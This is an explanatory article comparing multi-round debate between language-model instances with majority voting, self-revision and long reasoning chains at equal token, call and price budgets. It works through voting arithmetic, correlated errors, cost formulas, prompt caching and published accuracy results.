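# Multi-round debate between language models compared with diverse sampling at an equal token budget

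## How language models are sampled, voted over and asked to revise

Multi-round debate aims to get more accurate answers from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Several copies of a model answer the same question, read each other's answers and then rewrite their own. Debate here means cooperative revision, not the contest between AI systems before a human judge that researchers have proposed as a way of overseeing AI. The technique needs no retraining, but the models have to write several times as much text. The same computation could be used for a longer stretch of reasoning, or for many separate answers with a vote among them. The question is which use of a fixed number of tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) yields the most correct answers.

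### Tokens, temperature and why answers vary

A token is usually shorter than a word and longer than a letter. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives the prefix "re", the word "run" and the question mark as examples, and puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the text. The model then computes the next set of scores from the longer text.

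Temperature is the setting that governs the pick. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the token's probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A small T stretches the gaps between scores, so that the top token takes nearly all the probability, and a large T flattens them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-service model with four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

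| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask to clarify | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

At temperature 0, the software always takes the top-scoring token, with no random draw. Researchers call this greedy decoding. At any higher temperature, two runs on the same question can diverge at any token, and every later token is then chosen based on different preceding text.

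Even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output. Computers round when they add numbers, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and that order can depend on which other requests the server is processing in the same batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a last-digit difference is enough to swap two tokens that are nearly tied. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured the effect in two small, older models. When the same prompt was repeated exactly at temperature 0, the share of distinct outputs was about 24% for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, almost every run gave new text. Two solutions can still reach the same answer while wording their steps differently.

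### Chains of thought, and the tests that recur

Most of the text in a model's response to a hard question consists of intermediate steps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that prompting a model to write out these steps can make it more accurate. In one question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the examples in the prompt gave only answers, the model replied 27. When the examples included intermediate steps, the model wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, the correct answer. On grade-school word problems, this change alone more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models tested.

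In one of their control experiments, the model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, and in another it wrote the reasoning only after its answer. In both, it did about as well as with no reasoning at all. So at least for the models of 2022, extra tokens improved accuracy only when they contained reasoning and came before the answer. Many later models write out their reasoning without any examples in the prompt.

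The comparisons between debate and its rivals mostly run on a handful of public tests:

- GSM8K: about 8,500 grade-school math word problems, each needing two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*.
- MATH: problems from mathematics competitions, a larger and much harder set than GSM8K.
- MMLU: multiple-choice questions with four options each, on school, university and professional subjects.
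- MMLU-Pro: a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.
- GPQA: graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists.
- CommonsenseQA: five-option questions about everyday knowledge, such as where Sammy might go to find people (the answer is "populated areas", not "race track" or "desert").

GSM8K and MATH require a free-form answer, usually a number or an expression, while the other tests are multiple choice, with the wrong answers supplied. This difference matters a good deal for voting.

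### Five ways to spend more on one question

The simplest way to use more tokens is to let a single chain run longer. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes forcing this by blocking the marker that would end the model's reasoning and appending the word "Wait", so that the model continues and often re-examines what it has written. However, *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (2026) notes that across many studies, longer responses tend to be less accurate. This is probably partly because hard questions lead to longer chains, but *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) also cites evidence that lengthening a chain can itself lower accuracy.

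Majority voting instead divides the tokens among parallel responses. The model answers the question several times from scratch at a temperature above zero, and the software discards the reasoning and returns the most frequent final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, which many papers call self-consistency. Sampling 40 responses per question rather than one raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, but only from 79.0% to 80.7% on CommonsenseQA.

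Voting requires answers that software can match against each other, and it can return only the most common one, while a checker can return a less common one. Cobbe and colleagues trained one model to estimate whether a solution was correct, had another write 100 solutions to each problem, and returned the highest-scoring solution. The gain on GSM8K was roughly what they would have expected from a model 30 times larger. Accuracy rose up to about 400 samples and then began to fall, because a trained checker makes mistakes and a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that it scores highly. Exact checkers, such as a test suite for code or a program that verifies proofs, exist only for some kinds of question.

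In self-revision, the model receives its own earlier answer and rewrites it. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) describes the standard form as a loop in which the model criticises its draft, revises it and repeats. Criticism that comes from running the code or looking something up gives the model new information. Without such outside feedback, self-correction often fails to improve reasoning, according to the literature that *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) reviews. In an early test by Du, Li and colleagues (2023), reported in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, revision raised a ChatGPT model's score from 67.0% to 72.1% on arithmetic but lowered it from 63.9% to 57.7% on MMLU. Each figure has a margin of four to five points, so neither change is conclusive.

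In debate, the fifth option and the main subject of that paper, each instance revises its answer using a prompt that also includes other instances' answers. An answer that a reviser receives from another instance or model is called a reference answer, and it may be wrong.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, gives the same wrong answer otherwise, and each sample is independent of the others. A majority vote over three samples is correct if all three are right, with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, or if exactly two are, with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, for a total of 64.8%. With nine samples, at least five must be right, which has a probability of 73.3%. As the number of samples grows, the probability of a correct vote approaches 100%, a result that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 work on juries.

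By the same arithmetic, voting lowers accuracy when the model is right less than half the time. If the model is right 40% of the time, nine votes return the right answer only 26.7% of the time, because the wrong answer is more likely to win the majority.

Voting works better when errors are scattered across several wrong answers. Suppose the same 40% model spreads its mistakes evenly over six wrong answers, 10% each. The right answer is then the most common one, and three votes (with ties broken at random) raise accuracy from 40% to 47.2%. If all the mistakes fell on a single wrong answer, three votes would lower accuracy to 35.2%. The effect of voting depends on whether the right answer is more probable than each wrong one taken separately. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, as the number of samples grows, the more probable of two answers almost certainly gets more votes,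 whether or not it is right.

Voting can find the right answer even when most samples are wrong, provided the errors are scattered over many different answers. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 samples per problem from a small Llama model on 500 MATH problems. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, yet voting got 45% of them right. Voting reached that level by about 64 samples and hardly improved afterwards. Errors can scatter much less on a four-option test than on a free-answer test, because they must all fall on three wrong options, one of which is often written to be tempting.

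The other limit is that voting can fail to pick a right answer the model has produced. In the same analysis, a larger Llama model (8 billion parameters) averaged 77% accuracy on GSM8K with single samples and 87% with a vote. Among 10,000 samples per problem, at least one was correct for essentially every problem. A perfect checker could therefore have gained the remaining 13 points, which voting could not do with any number of samples.

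### When errors go together

The gain from 60% to 73.3% depends on the samples' errors being independent, and across a whole test they are not. In the extreme case, where all nine samples always give the same answer, voting leaves accuracy at 60%.

The realistic case is in between and can be worse. Suppose a model averages 60% on a two-option test, where half the questions are easy and it gets them right 90% of the time, and the other half are misleading and it gets them right 30% of the time. A majority vote over nine samples raises accuracy to 99.9% on the easy half but lowers it to 9.9% on the misleading half. The average drops to 54.9%, which is worse than taking a single sample. The draws on any one question are still independent, and Bay and Yearick measured almost no correlation between repeated runs of a model on a fixed problem. The samples fail together because the same model is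 answering the same misleading question each time.

Many papers compress this into a single number, the effective number of votes:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two votes. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which count as 2.6 independent attempts. The formula is useful as a warning but predicts the outcome of a vote poorly. In the imaginary test above, ρ is 0.375 and nine votes count as 2.25, which suggests a slight gain, but voting loses five points. Bay and Yearick point out more generally that the formula measures how precisely a set of samples estimates average accuracy, while the outcome of a vote depends on which answer is most common on each question.

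Polling different models instead of one model repeatedly helps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option MMLU questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Picking among the wrong options at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. The errors of more accurate models coincided more often, even when the models came from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the formula to nine models labelling the same items and found that they provided 2.2 effective votes.

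An extreme example comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where a vote among 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%. When several models missed the same question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The comparison slightly disadvantages voting, because the other 14 voters were all weaker than the best model, and because in practice one has to know in advance which model is best. Still, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, 14.1 percentage points more than the vote got right.

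### What counts as an equal budget

Every method above improves on a single short answer in some settings, so such a gain is weak evidence that the tokens were used well. The useful comparisons give each method the same token budget, the number of tokens it may use on one question. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) reviews studies of this kind and reports that plain majority voting frequently beats more elaborate strategies on single-turn reasoning tasks when budgets are equal. The ranking may also depend on the question. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) suggests that revising one attempt can suit easier problems, while harder but still solvable ones may need a wider search.

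Papers differ in how they count an equal token budget. Some count only the tokens the model generates, while others also count the input tokens it reads. The choice makes little difference for independent samples when the question is short, because the model reads only the question for each sample. It matters more for revision, because every earlier answer included in a prompt adds input tokens.

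## How a debate runs and what it costs in calls and tokens

Many later papers copy or modify the form of debate that Du and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each debater is an instance, a separate running copy of a model with its own prompt. In each round, every instance receives one request, or call, and returns one response. In round 1, the instances answer independently. Each later round is an exchange, in which they read earlier answers before responding.

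### From independent answers to a final vote

The procedure has five steps:

1. Every instance receives the question in the same starting prompt and answers it alone. For GSM8K, the prompt asks for an explanation and a final number in a marked box.
2. The software builds a new prompt for each instance, into which it pastes the full responses of all the other instances, reasoning included.
3. Each instance writes an updated response.
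4. The software repeats steps 2 and 3 with the updated responses, for a number of rounds that the experimenters fix in advance.
5. The software extracts the answer from each instance's last response and returns the most frequent one.

Du and colleagues mostly used three instances and two rounds to limit computation. All the instances use the same model and prompt, so any disagreement in round 1 comes from random sampling.

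There were two versions of the prompt for an updated response. The "short" prompt was an instruction to base the update on the other instances' opinions. The "long" prompt was an instruction to use those opinions as additional advice, which leaves an instance more room to keep its own answer. The names refer to the length of the debates, because instances given the short prompt agree sooner. After three rounds on GSM8K, agreement among instances of GPT-3.5, the ChatGPT model of the time, was 96.1% with the short prompt and 92.3% with the long one.

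The paper illustrates the procedure with two instances working through a word problem. A treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The total is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595 gems.

| Round | Instance 1 | Instance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 595 |
| 2 | 560 | 595 |
| 3 | 595 | 595 |

In round 1, instance 1 called the number of rubies x and wrote the emeralds as 2(x − 35), which puts the 35 in the wrong place. Instead of working out x from the number of diamonds, it tried a few values and settled on x = 40. Instance 2 solved the problem correctly. In round 2, instance 1 took the figure of 140 rubies from instance 2's solution but kept part of its own mistake, computing 2 × 140 − 35 = 245 emeralds and a total of 560. In round 3, it wrote that it agreed with instance 2 and gave 595. That response contains no new calculation of the emeralds,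 so it is hard to tell whether instance 1 had found its mistake or merely copied the answer.

In the code that Du and colleagues published, the script breaks a tie by returning whichever answer comes first in its list. If the treasure-chest debate had stopped after two rounds, with 560 listed before 595, the result would have been 560. When there is only one instance, the script has no other answers to paste in and sends a plain request to double-check, so self-revision is in effect a debate with one participant. Each call resends the instance's whole transcript, which contains the question, its own earlier answers and all the answers it has received, and this greatly increases token use.

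The instances usually agree by the end of a debate. Du and colleagues report final agreement of about 89% on arithmetic, GSM8K and MMLU, so the closing vote still decides some questions. Another of their tasks was writing short biographies of computer scientists. Majority voting doesn't work there because no two biographies match, but debate still produces revised biographies.

### Variants

The most common change is to shorten what each instance reads. Du and colleagues noticed that in long debates the models struggled to process the whole transcript and mostly used the most recent answers. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) limit each prompt to the question, the instance's own previous answer and the other instances' previous answers. If the answers do not fit into the prompt, an extra call summarises them. They number the independent answers as round 0, so their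 two rounds take three responses from each instance.

A debate between two instances uses the fewest calls and tokens, but if they disagree, neither answer has a majority. A further call to a model acting as judge can settle the final answer. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two models each make an initial decision, give the other feedback and decide again, and a judge model settles any remaining disagreement. If each step takes one call per model, this takes six calls, or seven with the judge. Du and colleagues describe a more adversarial design by Liang and colleagues, in which one model answers, another argues for a different answer, and a moderator model steers the conversation until they converge. A judge can also choose among responses when software cannot tell which ones agree. *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (Yang, Yi and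 colleagues, 2025) used a vote for mathematics but a judge for its safety tests, where the responses were free text.

Another variant keeps the reference answer fixed. One call produces the reference answer, from the same model or a different one. A second call produces a first draft, which the model then revises k times, as in ordinary self-revision but with the reference answer in every prompt. This takes k + 2 calls. The model receives no new outside information after the first revision, whereas in a debate the other answers change from round to round.

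Finally, the instances can exchange less text. Du and colleagues tried passing on only the final answers, without the reasoning, but this lowered accuracy on all three tests. They also tried summarizing the other instances' answers, and did so whenever five or more instances took part. *GroupDebate* (2024) splits the instances into small groups, which debate internally and pass summaries to each other every few rounds. With six instances in three pairs, each instance reads two answers instead of six in a within-group exchange, counting its own.

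### Counting calls and tokens

Let n be the number of instances, R the number of rounds, q the length of the question in tokens and m the length of a response. Suppose for simplicity that all responses are equally long, and ignore the few dozen tokens of instructions in each prompt. Every instance makes one call per round, so

calls = nR

generated tokens = nRm

The number of input tokens depends on how much of the debate each instance reads. Every call includes the question, which adds up to nRq tokens. If an instance reads only the answers of the last round, its own included, it reads nm tokens of answers in each exchange. All n instances together read n²m, and there are R − 1 exchanges:

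input tokens (last round only) = nRq + n²(R − 1)m

If each instance reads everything written so far, it reads n(r − 1) earlier answers in round r. The sum 0 + 1 + … + (R − 1) equals R(R − 1)/2, so

input tokens (everything) = nRq + n²mR(R − 1)/2

A majority vote over nR samples takes the same number of calls and generates the same number of tokens as the debate, but each call's input is only the question, for a total of nRq input tokens. The debate's extra tokens therefore all come from the answers its instances read. Their number grows with the square of the number of instances and, if each instance reads the answers from all earlier rounds, also roughly with the square of the number of rounds.

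In this example, three instances debate a 150-token question for three rounds. Each response is 300 tokens long, so the debate generates 2,700 tokens. The table compares it with three other ways of generating the same number, assuming that a generated token costs five times as much as an input token. The last column shows how many tokens the models must write one after another, which sets a lower limit on the waiting time.

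| Method | Calls | Generated | Input | Total | Price (vote = 1) | Written in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine votes | 9 | 2,700 | 1,350 | 4,050 | 1.00 | 300 |
| Debate, last round only | 9 | 2,700 | 6,750 | 9,450 | 1.36 | 900 |
| Debate, everything | 9 | 2,700 | 9,450 | 12,150 | 1.55 | 900 |
| Fixed reference, 7 revisions | 9 | 2,700 | 5,550 | 8,250 | 1.28 | 2,400 |
| One long chain | 1 | 2,700 | 150 | 2,850 | 0.92 | 2,700 |

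The number of votes that the last-round debate has to beat depends on what one counts. If one counts calls, it is nine. At the five-to-one price, the debate costs 1.36 times as much as nine votes, so it has to beat 12. In total tokens, it uses 2.33 times as many as nine votes, or 9,450 at 450 per vote, so it has to beat 21. The read-everything debate uses 12,150 tokens, as many as 27 votes.

These ratios depend on the length of the question. For the last-round version, the total relative to an equal number of votes is

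1 + [n(R − 1)/R] × [m/(q + m)]

With a 150-token question, this gives a ratio of 2.33. If the question comes with a 2,000-token document, which must also be included in the prompt for every vote, the ratio falls to 1.24. Adding instances raises the ratio. With the 150-token question and no document, ten instances over two rounds use 4.33 times as many tokens as 20 votes.

### Dividing the same calls between instances and rounds

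A fixed number of calls allows several kinds of debate. Yang and colleagues allowed 16 responses per problem and ran debates of two instances for eight rounds, four for four, and eight for two, against a vote over 16 samples. All of these generate about the same number of tokens, if responses are equally long. With the lengths from the example above, they differ widely in what the instances read:

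| Arrangement | Total, last round only | Total, everything | Rounds to wait for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 votes | 7,200 | 7,200 | 1 |
| 8 instances × 2 rounds | 26,400 | 26,400 | 2 |
| 4 instances × 4 rounds | 21,600 | 36,000 | 4 |
| 2 instances × 8 rounds | 15,600 | 40,800 | 8 |

Two instances debating for many rounds use the fewest tokens of any arrangement if they read only the last round, but the most if they read all previous rounds. If a paper reports only "16 responses" for each method, readers can't see that one debate may use more than twice as many tokens as another, or that debate and voting also differ in token use.

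Sixteen is also a maximum, because on mathematics problems the debates ended as soon as all the instances agreed. If three instances agree in round 1 on 60% of the questions and need all three rounds on the rest, the average debate takes 5.4 calls instead of nine. A vote can also stop early, for example once five of nine samples have given the same answer, so a fair comparison would let both methods stop early.

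*GroupDebate* reports that a debate between three instances of GPT-3.5 over five rounds used 101 times the tokens of a single answer on arithmetic problems. The debate took 15 calls, and 15 separate samples would have used about 15 times the tokens of a single answer. For a very short question, the read-everything formula gives a factor of at most 105. The measured figure is close to that, but the match may be partly a coincidence because the debates in that paper passed summaries by default. With four instances, going from one round to four multiplied the calls by 4 and the tokens by 17 on GSM8K and 29 on arithmetic.

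Summaries save tokens mainly when all instances share one. With ten instances, one exchange and answers of 300 tokens again, passing on the full answers means reading 10 × 10 × 300 = 30,000 tokens. If one extra call writes a single 300-token summary for everybody, that call reads 3,000 tokens, and the ten instances then read 6,000 (the summary and their own previous answers). But if each instance gets its own summary of the other nine answers, the summarising calls alone read 27,000 tokens, which removes the saving unless the instances would otherwise have reread the full answers in later rounds. This is why the formula for token use in *GroupDebate* for debate with summaries, which in the notation above grows as nRq + (n²R + nR²)m, still contains the square of the number of instances. Splitting the instances into groups reduces that term, and in the paper's experiments it cut total tokens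 by up to 51.7%.

Shorter messages save money and also help the prompt fit into the model's context window, the most text it can process at once. On the MATH problems, debates of six instances over three rounds exceeded GPT-3.5's limit even with summaries. Recent models have far larger windows, but when a team sets a limit on the window, the text a model reads and its own reasoning must share that space. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) starts from this trade-off.

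### What each measure favours

Calls are the easiest thing to count, and the crudest. A prompt of 150 tokens counts as much as one of 2,000, which favours debate over voting. A response of 2,700 tokens counts as much as one of 300, which favours a single long chain over everything else. Matching calls does not even match the text that the models write, because revisions can be longer or shorter than first answers. Du and colleagues compared debates of three instances and two rounds with votes over six samples, so that each method made six calls. Their counts of generated tokens per question came out as follows:

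| Test | Six votes | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 564 | 548 |
| GSM8K | 660 | 524 |
| MMLU | 422 | 528 |
| Choosing a chess move | 49 | 200 |

The debate produced 21% fewer output tokens than the vote on GSM8K, 25% more on MMLU, and about four times as many on chess. The chess task was to give a single move, and the first answers were only about eight tokens long, so any comment on the other moves made the revisions much longer.

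Generated tokens are a better measure than calls when response lengths vary, but they leave out input tokens. Debate uses far more of those than voting does, so this measure also favours debate. Counting input and generated tokens equally overstates the compute that debate uses, because an input token takes less compute to process than a generated token takes to produce.

Input and output tokens differ because a processor can take in all the tokens of a prompt together but has to produce the response one token at a time. Prices partly reflect this difference. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompt caching* lists output tokens at five times the price of input tokens for every Claude model. For Claude Opus 5.5, input costs $4 per million tokens and output $20. At those prices, the nine votes in the worked example cost 5.9 cents per question, and the last-round debate costs 8.1 cents.

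Whether a debate or a vote uses more resources can depend on whether we count calls, tokens or money. Du and colleagues also compared ten instances debating over two rounds with a vote over 50 samples. The vote made 50 calls and the debate made 20. With the lengths from the worked example, and with full answers passed on, the debate would process 39,000 tokens and the vote 22,500. At the five-to-one price, the vote would cost 1.31 times as much as the debate.

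People who run models on their own machines pay for hardware time rather than per token. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) timed small models on a workstation with two graphics cards. Compared with nine votes, debates generated 1.06 times as many tokens, used 3.42 times as many in total, and took 1.61 times as long. On that machine, reading a token took clearly less time than writing one, but reading still added substantially to the running time. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) puts the cost of a debate between small models on one's own hardware at roughly a tenth of a cent per problem.

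Debate also uses more tokens than self-revision, for the same reason. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), debates used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens as instances that revised their answers in isolation, across three small models and two tests.

### Why the rounds have to wait for each other

The nine samples of a vote can all run at the same time because none depends on another. In a debate, only calls in the same round can run at the same time. A prompt in round 2 contains the other instances' answers from round 1, so the software cannot send it until those instances have finished. Each round therefore takes as long as its slowest response.

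Debate rounds run one after another, so three rounds take at least three times as long as one response. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports 0.3 to 1 second per response for small models on local hardware and 3 to 15 seconds for reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. At those speeds, a three-round debate between reasoning models takes 9 to 45 seconds, while a vote takes 3 to 15 seconds if the hardware can generate all the responses at once. In *MADIAVE* (2025), where models debated product attributes that a listing implies but does not state, two rounds took 1.78 to 2.62 times as long as one.

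Voting compares best on waiting time, but only if the hardware can run the samples in parallel. On a machine that handles one call at a time, nine votes and a nine-call debate both generate 2,700 tokens in sequence, and the debate takes longer only because it has more to read. One long chain and the fixed-reference variant are slow on any hardware because almost all their tokens must be generated one after another.

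### Reusing input that the model has already read

In a debate, much of the text an instance reads has already been read by that instance or another. As a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate results for every token, and prompt caching stores these results so that a later call can reuse them. The results for a token depend on all the text before it, so standard prompt caching can reuse them only where the new prompt is identical to the old one from the beginning, as *When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains.

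Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store a prompt for five minutes, and between 0.025 and 0.1 times the normal price to read it back, depending on the model. The minimum prompt length is 512 tokens on its newest models and up to 4,096 on some older ones. OpenAI sets the minimum at 1,024 tokens for GPT-5.6 and later models, and also charges 1.25 times the input price to store a prompt.

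In the worked example, caching does not make the vote cheaper, because the 150-token question is too short to store. Input makes up only 9% of the vote's cost anyway. Caching does reduce the cost of the read-everything debate, because each instance's round 3 prompt begins with its complete 1,050-token prompt from round 2. At the prices for Claude Opus 5.5, where reading cached tokens costs 0.05 times the normal price, storing and reusing that prompt lowers the debate's cost from 1.55 to 1.40 times the vote's. This assumes no payment for storing the round 3 prompts, which no later call will use.

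In its usual form, the last-round debate gains nothing from prompt caching, because each instance sees its own answer in a different place from the others, so the prompts diverge right after the question. A developer could instead start every prompt with the question and all three answers in the same order, and identify the instance's own answer only at the end. One call per exchange would then store the shared 1,050 tokens and the other two would read them back, which would reduce the debate's price to 1.13 times that of the vote. A small drawback is that the three calls could no longer start at the same moment, because stored text becomes available only once the first response has started.

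With long documents, caching also makes voting cheaper, since all the samples share the same opening text. Caching narrows the price gap between debate and voting but doesn't change the number of tokens in the prompts, so it doesn't affect a comparison that counts all tokens.

Some researchers want to reuse stored results even when the preceding text differs. *KVCOMM* (2025) notes that each instance normally reprocesses the shared messages in full at every turn. Its method stores examples of how the intermediate results shift when the text before them changes, and uses these to estimate the results for a new prompt. *When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems* found that this kind of reuse can work well for the instances that write the answers but still change which answer a judge model picks.

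## The case that models improve by reading each other's answers

A debate uses more tokens than a vote over the same number of responses because the instances also have to read each other's responses. Supporters of debate argue that the reading improves the answers enough to justify the extra tokens. A vote uses only the final answers, but a model that reads the reasoning behind them can find a mistake or reuse the good steps of a solution that went wrong later. Sometimes it can work out an answer that no instance started with.

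### What reading could add to a vote

Du and colleagues give an example from a debate between ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. When 40% of it has arrived, her computer restarts to install updates, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin the download again. The right answer is 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes. ChatGPT correctly included the first 40 minutes and the 20-minute restart, but then counted only the remaining 60% of the file and answered 120. Bard calculated that the whole file takes 100 minutes, but then reasoned incorrectly and gave 100 as the total. In round 2, ChatGPT used the full 100 minutes for the second download and answered 160.

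A vote between the wrong answers 120 and 100 cannot return the correct answer, 160, which the models reached through debate. Du and colleagues report many cases in which every model began with a wrong answer but the debate ended with the right one. However, another independent attempt might also have produced 160, so the example doesn't show that debate finds correct answers that no model gave at first more often than fresh samples would.

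In *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in general terms that a solution with a wrong result can contain correct intermediate steps, and that a method that only picks one of several solutions cannot combine the correct steps from different ones. They add that models are more reliable at judging solutions than at producing them.

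Another of Du and colleagues' examples fits this second point. Six positive integers are written on the faces of a cube, each corner is labelled with the product of the three faces that meet there, and the labels add up to 1,001. The models had to find the sum of the faces. The solution is hard to find but easy to check. The sum of the labels equals the product of the three sums of opposite faces, and 1,001 is 7 × 11 × 13, so the faces add up to 31. In round 1, three instances each chose a different answer (18, 1,001 and 31), so a vote would have been tied. In round 2, all three chose 31.

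Reading other answers helps on average only if right answers persuade more often than wrong ones. Du and colleagues noticed that instances of a model rarely gave up facts that the model stated consistently across samples, but readily changed their answers on facts where its samples varied. If a model's consistent answers are mostly correct, this should move a group towards the truth. *Physics of Agents* (2026) tracked groups of models that exchanged messages about factual questions, and found that for every model tested, majorities switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong.

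*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) used a separate model to rate the reasoning in each debate. Instances that followed highly rated reasoning ended up with the correct answer more than 90% of the time. For most models, the figure was below 55% when instances did not follow such reasoning. Part of that gap probably comes from question difficulty, since easy questions produce both good reasoning and right answers. In the same experiments, instances were less likely to correct themselves when the majority was against them.

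### The results from 2023

Du and colleagues' main comparisons, with three instances of GPT-3.5 and two rounds, came out as follows. The ± figures are roughly one standard error:

| Test | One answer | Self-revision | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 ± 4.7% | 72.1 ± 4.5% | 69.0 ± 4.6% | 81.8 ± 2.3% |
| GSM8K | 77.0 ± 4.2% | 75.0 ± 4.3% | 81.0 ± 3.9% | 85.0 ± 3.5% |
| MMLU | 63.9 ± 4.8% | 57.7 ± 5.0% | none | 71.1 ± 4.6% |
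| Biographies | 66.0 ± 2.2% | 68.3 ± 2.9% | none | 73.8 ± 2.3% |

Debate came first on all four, but its budget was larger. Debate used at least six responses and the vote used three, so some of debate's lead may come from the extra responses alone.

How much this matters depends on the test. On arithmetic problems such as 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27, a vote over three answers scored only two points higher than a single answer, and three more answers would have had to add almost 13 points to match debate. On GSM8K, they would have had to add four points, as many as the vote had already gained over a single answer. Each test had 100 problems, so debate's lead on GSM8K is four problems and could easily be luck. Its lead on arithmetic is more than two standard errors and harder to dismiss.

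This comparison did not include a vote on MMLU, although multiple-choice answers are easy to count. The biographies covered 524 computer scientists, and ChatGPT judged whether each biography agreed with a list of facts from Wikipedia. Invented claims about anything outside the list did not lower the score.

Several smaller experiments also supported debate. Accuracy on arithmetic rose with every added instance, and with every added round up to the fourth. Telling the instances to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician raised the MMLU score from 71.1% to 74.2%. On 20 GSM8K problems, Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and the two in debate solved 17. But Du and colleagues also saw debates in which the instances agreed on a wrong answer and then confidently affirmed it.

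### A comparison at equal cost

The best recent evidence for debate at an equal budget comes from a University of Göttingen paper, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran 34 configurations of voting, self-revision, debate and a related method called mixture-of-agents on 1,000 randomly chosen MMLU-Pro questions. They used Llama 3.1 70B, which does not write a long chain of thought by default.

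The Göttingen researchers compared methods by estimated hardware time, calculated from the numbers of input and generated tokens. Under their assumptions (eight graphics cards, 16 requests at once), reading a token takes about a twelfth of the time of writing one. This ratio is more favorable to debate than commercial prices are. In the previous section's worked example, the read-everything debate cost 1.55 times as much as nine votes when a written token was priced at five times a read one. Under the Göttingen assumptions, it would take 1.23 times as much hardware time.

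With budgets of up to about 20 times the cost of a single answer, the best configuration of each method scored as follows:

| Method | Best configuration | Responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | | 1 | 64.3% |
| Majority vote | 10 samples | 10 | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 instances, 2 rounds | 8 | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 proposers, 4 layers | 16 | 71.4% |

Self-revision scored below the single answer despite costing more.

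These four budgets differ. With the question and response lengths from the worked example, the debate would use slightly fewer tokens than the ten votes, and the mixture-of-agents would use about twice as many as the votes. The difference probably puts voting at little disadvantage, because a vote over 20 samples did no better than one over ten.

### Mixture-of-agents

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, introduced the method that came first in Göttingen. It arranges the calls in layers:

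1. In the first layer, several instances called proposers answer the question independently.
2. In each middle layer, every proposer reads all the answers from the layer before and writes a new one.
3. In the last layer, a single instance, the aggregator, reads the latest answers and writes the final response.

The prompt contains a warning that some of the answers may be biased or incorrect, and an instruction to write a better response that does more than repeat them. The method does not end with a vote. Each prompt includes only the previous layer's answers, so prompts do not grow from layer to layer as they do in a debate where the instances keep the whole transcript. The proposers can be different models, but Wunderlich and colleagues used copies of one model for their main results.

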